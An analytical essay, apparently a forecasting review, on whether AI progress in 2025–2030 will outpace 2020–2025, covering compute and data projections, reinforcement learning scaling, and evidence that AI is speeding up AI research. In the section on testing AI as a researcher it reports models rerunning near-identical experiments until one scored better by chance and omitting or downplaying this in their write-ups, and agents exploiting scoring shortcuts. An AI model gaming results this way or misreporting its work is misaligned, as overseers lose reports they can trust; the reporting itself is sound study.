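Nesov has since revised his projection. He now works from the electrical power that a leading company is likely to have for training, and from the chips that will be available each year. He also estimates how much data each model would ideally use, assuming that developers have about 200 trillion tokens of distinct data, perhaps half of it text:

| Year of model | Training compute | Ideal amount of data |
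| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1.3×10^27 | 160 trillion tokens |
| 2027 | 6×10^27 | 350 trillion |
| 2028 | 2×10^28 | 900 trillion |
| 2029 | 8×10^28 | 1,800 trillion |
| 2030 | 1×10^29 | 2,000 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2×10^29 | 3,000 trillion |

Compute in this table grows almost fourfold a year from 2026 to 2029, then only about 1.7-fold a year until 2031. His estimate for 2026 is a third of what he had expected in 2025, so the growth arrived about a year late, but he now expects it to last longer. His new projection for 2031 is 60% higher than his old one, which would have given about 1.4×10^29 operations. His figure for 2030 is the same as Epoch AI's.

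These numbers are educated guesses because the companies publish very little about their training runs. Nesov has to assume how many chips each run uses, how long it lasts and how efficiently it works. Even so, his old and new estimates both put the sharp slowdown close to 2030.

The shortage of data gets worse partly because developers save compute by using "mixture of experts" models, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. These models take less compute to train, but they need more data to train each active parameter well. A model with one parameter in eight active needs about three times as much data per active parameter as an ordinary model, and a model with one in thirty active needs about six times as much. Nesov expects the largest models to go from one in eight to one in thirty in 2028, which is why the ideal amount of data jumps.

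Developers who run short of data can train on the same data several times. In early experiments, up to five passes were nearly as useful as fresh data. Developers can also make the model larger than it would otherwise need to be. The model of 2031 would be trained on its data about four times and have about four times as many active parameters as it would with unlimited data. The increase in compute would then improve the model less than the same increase did before.

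Epoch AI thinks that images, audio and video could increase the supply of training data tenfold or more, although nobody knows whether models would learn as much from them as from text. Models can also be trained on text that other models generate. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, which is more than 36 trillion a year. As with reinforcement learning, training on generated text works best where a computer can check the answers.

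Nesov thinks the 2028 model could be more capable than the 2026 one by about as much as Anthropic's Mythos 5 is more capable than its Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain from 2028 to 2031 would be about two-thirds as large and would take three years instead of two, so the yearly pace would fall by more than half. This estimate covers only pretraining with current methods, and he warns that a new algorithm could change it at any time.

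### Gains that developers can't repeat

In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much compute it would take to keep improving AI through reinforcement learning. He used two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One shows how o1's score on the AIME mathematics exam rises with reinforcement learning compute, and the other shows how it rises with inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each axis appears to cover a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

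Ord noticed that the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Results for o3 fit this estimate fairly well. Across o1 and o3 together, a 10,000-fold increase took the score on a similar exam from about 26% to 88%.

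This was still a bargain while developers were using very little reinforcement learning. If pretraining uses one unit of compute, the total cost changes like this:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above, but the last tenfold increase costs far more than the earlier ones. A chart at xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had caught up with its pretraining in compute. Ord thought that other companies were close behind, and that they might get one more jump from a tenfold increase before the cheap gains ended.

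He then compared this with earlier generations of GPT, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching the gain from one generation to the next takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. The slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so the same gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data center with five data centers and using five years' worth of the world's electricity to run them.

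The million-fold increase depends heavily on the slope. If the line were two-thirds as steep as the one for inference instead of half, the increase would be about 30,000-fold, which is still far out of reach. Ord's calculation also keeps the training method fixed, while developers are looking for more efficient ones.

Ord thought pretraining had also stalled, so he concluded that developers would have to rely mainly on inference compute. OpenAI had quickly withdrawn GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and people inside the company had reportedly found it disappointing. Some readers objected that compute usually increases a hundredfold between generations, so a tenfold increase should have produced a smaller improvement. They added that GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4 at fixing real software bugs.

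Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons to think the pause was temporary. Companies had run out of chips, and reinforcement learning offered a cheaper way to improve their models. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this view, since Mythos probably had a much larger pretraining run and the loss of OpenAI's models began falling faster in February. Ord himself had said the slump might be temporary.

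In 2025, Nesov raised a different doubt about reinforcement learning. He cited an experiment in which the trained models solved more problems than the original models when both had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mainly made the models more reliable at things they could already do. That explanation is less plausible for the models that solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, though those models also had better pretraining and far more inference compute.

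Inference compute costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord estimated that the first reasoning models got most of their gains from reasoning roughly 30 times as long, which makes each answer roughly 30 times as expensive. That is acceptable for an important mathematical problem but would be too expensive for many everyday tasks. More efficient systems lower this expense. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

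Ord is probably right that the cheap growth in reinforcement learning can happen only once. But most of it happened after o1 came out in late 2024, so most of the benefit falls in 2025–2030. His argument is a good reason to expect less from reinforcement learning in 2028 than in 2025, but a much weaker reason to expect less progress in 2025–2030 than in 2020–2025.

### Todd's fork

Benjamin Todd argues in the 80,000 Hours guide that, because of these limits, developers can't keep increasing compute and research staff at current rates much beyond 2030. Either AI will be earning enough money and doing enough research by then to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow. He expects this "moment of truth" to come between 2028 and 2032.

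The argument applies to people as well as chips. New ideas get harder to find, so Todd thinks a steady rate of algorithmic progress may require the research workforce to double every one to three years. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. Companies could keep doubling their research workforce at the required rate until the end of the decade, but the supply of suitable people would probably start to run out in the early 2030s. Slower growth in compute would also reduce the number of experiments researchers could run.

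If only compute growth slows, Todd thinks that two years of progress would take three to five. If growth in the workforce slows sharply too, it would take five to seven. We can use this to estimate the effect on the later period:

| Slowdown begins | Two years of progress then takes | Progress from 2025 to 2030, in years at the earlier pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2028 | 3–5 years | 3.8–4.3 |
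| January 2029 | 3–5 years | 4.4–4.7 |
| January 2029 | 5–7 years | 4.3–4.4 |
| After January 2030 | any length | 5 |

In these cases, the slow side of Todd's fork therefore reduces progress in 2025–2030 by at most about a quarter. If AI improves much faster before the slowdown than it did in 2020–2025, the later period could still see more progress overall. The slowdown would mainly affect the early 2030s.

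Todd doesn't expect a sudden stop, and many results are possible between his two outcomes. AI could do enough research to make up for some, but not all, of the lost growth. Developers could also find another source of improvement, as they did with reasoning models in 2024. He notes that this has happened every year or two, but that record is short and comes from a time when compute and staff were growing very fast. He puts very roughly 40% on AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that leads to them before 2036, and 30% on everything else.

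### Falling shares and deliberate delays

Money could run short earlier than Todd or Nesov expects. On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

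Share prices can fall while spending keeps rising, so two bad months in the market don't show that investment is ending. Large data centers take about two years to build. If investors pulled back now, most sites due to open in 2027 would probably still open, and the drop in new sites would appear in late 2028. Companies could cut chip orders sooner, because chips take only about half a year to arrive.

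A lasting fall in investment would slow compute growth in 2025–2030 far more than the limits that arrive in 2029. Suppose spending stopped rising at the start of 2027 and training runs got no longer. Better chips alone would make the largest run of January 2030 about 3.3 times as large as that of January 2027, compared with 64 times if compute grew fourfold each year. Projects already under construction would soften the effect, but a fall in investment is the most direct way for compute growth in 2025–2030 to fall behind that of 2020–2025.

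Companies could also slow down on purpose. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

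The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That seems plausible, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies can keep training. An effect that small would not change a comparison of two five-year periods.

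A rule that applied to every frontier company could matter much more. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each company produced two such models a year, the waits from 2027 to 2029 would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older models.

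## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

If training compute grows no faster in 2025–2030 than it did in 2020–2025, the main reason to expect faster progress is that AI now does part of the research that improves AI. It is hard to tell how much this speeds up progress, because the people with the best view of it work for AI companies, and most of them can only report how much faster their work feels.

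### How the loop works

Tom Davidson, who built an early formal model of this feedback loop in 2023, divides it into three stages. First, more capable AI supplies more research labor, such as writing code and running experiments. Second, that labor adds to total research effort, which also includes human labor and compute for experiments. Third, research effort produces better algorithms and therefore more capable AI, which can supply still more labor.

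Gains at one stage may not carry over to the next. AI can score higher on tests without becoming much more useful to researchers. Researchers who get more help from AI may still have to wait for the same chips. And the same effort may produce smaller improvements because the easy ones have already been made. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general. A simplified version for AI looks like this:

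g = k · L^a · E^b / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less compute to train a model of a given ability, and g is the growth rate of A. L is research labor from people and AI together, and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponents a and b set how much extra labor and extra compute help. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant.

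Suppose a is 0.4. If labor doubles while experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 32%, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. Now suppose β is 1, so that each doubling of A halves the progress that the same effort produces. If each doubling of A also quadruples research labor, the pace of progress is multiplied by 4^0.4/2, or about 0.87, so progress slows with each doubling. If each doubling of A instead increases labor eightfold, the multiplier is 8^0.4/2, or about 1.15, and progress accelerates.

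In general, if a 1% rise in A raises research labor by η%, the loop speeds up when aη is greater than β and fades when it is smaller. Before AI could help with research, the aη term was missing and ideas got harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

The condition can hold for a while and then fail. The equation assumes that extra labor always helps by the same proportion, but a thousand researchers sharing one chip would soon run out of useful things to do. If labor and experiment compute complement each other this strongly, a shrinks as labor grows, and a loop that had been speeding up starts to slow down.

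This condition is also stricter than necessary for progress to be faster in 2025–2030 than in 2020–2025. It determines whether progress could keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed, but both are still growing. If they grow at steady rates, the pace of progress in the equation eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without the loop, where s is aη/β. A loop half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself (s = 0.5) would therefore eventually double the pace. Reaching that pace could take years, and if growth in compute and staff slowed, the pace would fall in the same proportion.

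### Feeling faster, being faster and progressing faster

People often use one number, such as "4x", for three different things: how much more productive researchers feel, how much more productive they are, and how much faster AI progresses as a result.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the second of these would mean. The company would value two situations equally: its current one, and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up only the coding, by four times, the same work takes 62.5% as long, so the researcher becomes 1.6 times as productive.

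In Todd's review of the evidence from spring 2026, the three quantities come out very differently:

| Quantity | Estimate with Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- |
| How productive Anthropic's researchers felt | 4x |
| How productive they were, by Ryan Greenblatt's estimate | 1.6x |
| How fast AI progressed as a result | 1.2x |

The last step is smaller because research also needs compute. In the equation above, turning 1.6 into 1.2 requires an exponent of about 0.39 (ln 1.2 / ln 1.6). With the same exponent, a true fourfold gain in labor would speed up progress about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's own estimate was similar, at less than twofold.

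The 4x figure may have been too high for several reasons. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's survey was informal, and Todd thinks the heaviest users of AI were more likely to answer. In a separate survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its agent software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

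Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People can do a task much faster with AI and still gain little if they wouldn't otherwise have done it. That same month, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

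Experiments should give a better answer, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers were refusing to join its productivity study because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers now run several agents at once, and METR couldn't reliably measure how long each of their tasks took. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025, but the study gave little evidence of how much more.

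A third approach uses records of what people produced. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, argues that this implies more than a twofold gain in researchers' productivity from coding agents alone. If coding and other work each take half of a researcher's time and continue to do so, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5).

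This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. One reader of Kwa's note wrote that easier coding lets his team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion. His estimate is still a useful check on Greenblatt's 1.6x, because it doesn't depend on how productive people feel.

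### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster, instead of measuring productivity. METR staff did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

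METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

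When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models also sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If that is right, part of Anthropic's doubling came from catching up to a pace the field had already reached. The 1.4 figure is therefore more relevant for comparing 2025–2030 with 2020–2025, since that comparison is about the best models from any company.

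The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, and that adding the company's newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Including those models also makes a one-time jump at Mythos much harder to believe.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. The speedup came mostly from people working with AI, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

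Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the question.

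The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a particular problem, because they determine whether AI can keep speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this finding without the analysis.

METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticized redactions. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

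Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic and METR roughly agree, but they used much of the same data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

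### A forecast that moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts five days after METR published. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's two numbers to mean that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range.

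They stress that this is much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With the exponent from Todd's example, a 1.7-fold speedup would take about a 3.9-fold gain in research labor. Anthropic's researchers had reported almost exactly that gain from Mythos in the spring, when Todd and Greenblatt thought they were exaggerating. The exponent is too rough for this match to prove the researchers right, and by November they had half a year of newer models. But if METR is right, 1.6x is too low for late 2026.

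In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of the authors expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

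| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

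These methods overlap because several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. Most also leave out any further speedup from automation. The full model includes that speedup, which is partly why it gives the earliest date.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of that model had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. One reason is that the model started from a much smaller effect. Todd reports that in the spring the group estimated a productivity gain close to Greenblatt's 1.6x, which means a speedup of only about 1.2-fold. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model then took about two more years to reach an explosive takeoff. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would require the gain in research labor to rise from 1.6-fold to 3.9-fold. In the runs that do reach 1.7, AI's research judgment typically matches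 that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

An investigation into what had gone wrong with the model led to no strong conclusions, so it is risky to rely on the February date. Keeping only the few runs that match METR's estimate makes the model fit the present but doesn't fix whatever made it wrong. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the predicted dates later.

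METR's estimate could also be too high. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is about 1.2-fold, which is roughly consistent with the model's forecast. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who trusted the model in August should probably settle between its forecast and METR's central estimate. The AI Futures Project moved most of the way to METR's estimate, though it says other evidence also influenced it.

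### The case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam agrees that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that this feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

He argues that developers may need better AI just to keep up the current pace. AI has improved steadily while staff, money and compute multiplied, so each step has taken more resources than the last. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and March 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year. A 1.6-fold gain in productivity would replace less than one year of that growth. If hiring and compute growth slow near 2030, the pace might not rise even with AI doing a large share of the research.

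He also argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive numbers lead to much smaller gains in practice. For example, an eightfold rise in merged code would mean perhaps a threefold gain in research output by Kwa's reasoning, and applying Todd's exponent to that gain gives a speedup of about 1.5-fold.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate is less pessimistic than his. They calculate that the loop can sustain itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research 2.4 times as productive, less than the 4 times required for the loop to sustain itself.

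By that estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. The formula for a steady pace implies that AI could eventually make progress about two and a half times as fast as without the loop. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore be right that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, even if METR is right that its pace has doubled. Naam's estimate is harder to reconcile with METR's, because a loop with a tenth to a fifth of the required strength would eventually speed up progress by only 11% to 25%.

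Both estimates came out in September, before METR's report. Cunningham and colleagues already saw ample evidence that the 9% was rising, and Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's figures that it must have risen recently. METR's estimate avoids one of Naam's objections because it compares the abilities of finished models. If ideas had become harder to find or AI's gains had shrunk in practice, the 1.9 would already include that. But the estimate can't show whether the speedup will continue, which is what most of Naam's argument is about.

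Human bottlenecks could stop it. Tadepalli objects to the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. AI can do a share α of them, and people concentrate on the rest. Even with unlimited AI labor, research output can then rise by a factor of at most:

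(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labor can only double research output if AI can do a quarter of the tasks. If it can do half of them, output can rise about sixfold, and at 90% the limit is several hundredfold. Because so much of the gain comes from the last few tasks, a company could automate a lot of its research before seeing much of the benefit.

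AI also has to use less compute per task. Otherwise, a fixed number of chips is spread more thinly as AI takes on more tasks. Tadepalli's loop can therefore sustain itself only if two returns are both above 1. The first measures how fast AI lifts the limit set by human tasks, which Tadepalli estimates at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The second is the number of times that AI labor from the same chips doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Its estimate is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), barely above the threshold.

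The loop became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. The result depended mostly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The loop never became self-sustaining in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% figure is probably too high for the real world, because the model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers and not the compute they need for experiments.

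The loop could also work but speed up only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing algorithms against a clear measure, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could rapidly get better at improving AI while improving much more slowly at other work. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't rule this out.

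### Testing AI as a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test of AI's research skills. Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen. In that paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, blocked their internet access and asked them to beat a strong existing method. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

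On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and with equal running times it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as fishing for better results, but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention it. A research team would have to check all such work by hand, which would use up some of the time AI saves.

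Newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, but did worse than that method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several failed experiments. So these models also struggled to carry out an idea they didn't have to come up with themselves.

This is good evidence that these models couldn't replace a research team, but weaker evidence about how much they speed up a team's work, because a human could have supplied the idea and stopped the bad experiments early. Epoch AI also compared the models with one published success. Human researchers try many methods that fail, and nobody asked a human team to produce an equally good new method on demand with the same compute. We can't infer from one paper how often AI would succeed on others.

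*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a broader study, found a similar weakness in 252 solutions that AI agents had produced for AI research tasks. Only three were novel, and 16 exploited shortcuts in the scoring. The agents mostly improved results by combining established techniques. A lot of useful human research does the same, so this weakness limits what AI can do alone more than how much it can help researchers.

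AI did much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). Research taste is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. TasteVal tests the last two. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining or protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code, so a model can't do well just by being a good programmer.

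Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. The experts then worked with the same coding AI and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip, but they couldn't use AI to plan or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

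The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In the equation for the loop, a higher multiplier would act like more experiment compute, the input that extra labor can't replace, so it would weaken one of the main arguments that the loop must fade.

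But the models' final results improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no acceleration. Newer models matched an expert's result much sooner but didn't improve on it any faster. A company benefits from both, but improving on experts' results matters more for discovering new methods. This also helps explain how Opus 5.5 could beat experts here when slightly older models did so badly on Epoch AI's test, which asked them to improve on a strong existing method.

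TasteVal's tasks also give quick feedback and clear scores on problems chosen in advance. Someone planning a lab's next large training run has none of these advantages. The speedup was measured on experiments run one after another on a single chip, so it may not apply to a company running thousands of experiments at once.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improving research taste alone would make the loop explosive rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These results assume that the compute multiplier reflects taste in real frontier research and that it will keep doubling every 3 months. The slower trend in final scores would give much less reason to expect such a change before 2030.

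## Judging progress beyond benchmark scores

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that a computer can mark. The evidence on other kinds of progress is more mixed. In mathematics, AI achieved more in the autumn of 2026 than in all of 2020–2025, and AI companies have added far more revenue since 2025 than before it. AI is also getting better at open-ended work, but nobody has a good measure of how fast. Employment figures show little effect of AI in either period.

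### Work that a computer can't mark

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

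That is a real improvement in one year, but it doesn't give a rate of progress to compare with 2020–2025. GPT-3 and GPT-4 would probably both have been clearly below the bar, even though GPT-4 was much more capable. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had already used on Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test. The model reads a short argument and a critique of it, then rates the critique. Models rate critiques because experts can often agree on whether, for example, a particular objection to utilitarianism is any good, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory.

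One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from two plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim, which is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes. A better critique is that the second premise can be true only if her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the bad critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, and the good one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, gave the bad critique full marks for correctness and 0.9 for strength.

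Epoch AI reports LMCA results as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree, so the highest realistic score is about 85.

More capable models did better on the test, but Cooper and colleagues found that letting them reason before answering usually didn't help, although reasoning had raised mathematics scores enormously. If newer models still gain little from reasoning on LMCA, the speed-up of 2024 may have done little for this kind of work. However, a model could do well on the test by recognizing style, because long critiques by the researchers themselves are almost always strong and AI-written ones are usually weak.

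Reinforcement learning favors work that a computer can check because the developer must score every attempt the model makes, and there may be millions. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short text. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to rate a million attempts.

Some verdicts also arrive too late to be much use, since it can take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Developers can use a second AI as the judge, but the first model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. An AI that rated arguments as well as experts would ease this problem, so a large rise in LMCA scores could be an early sign that progress on open-ended work is about to speed up.

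METR has seen the same weakness in its pre-release evaluations. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. In September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from the public model Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

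Agents have also done badly on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kapoor and colleagues cite this study to support their claim of a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The two rejections are good evidence of a gap, but they can't show that it is growing.

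Better evidence that it is growing comes from Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside AI companies. By his figures, a projection from benchmarks put the best 80%-success time horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes.

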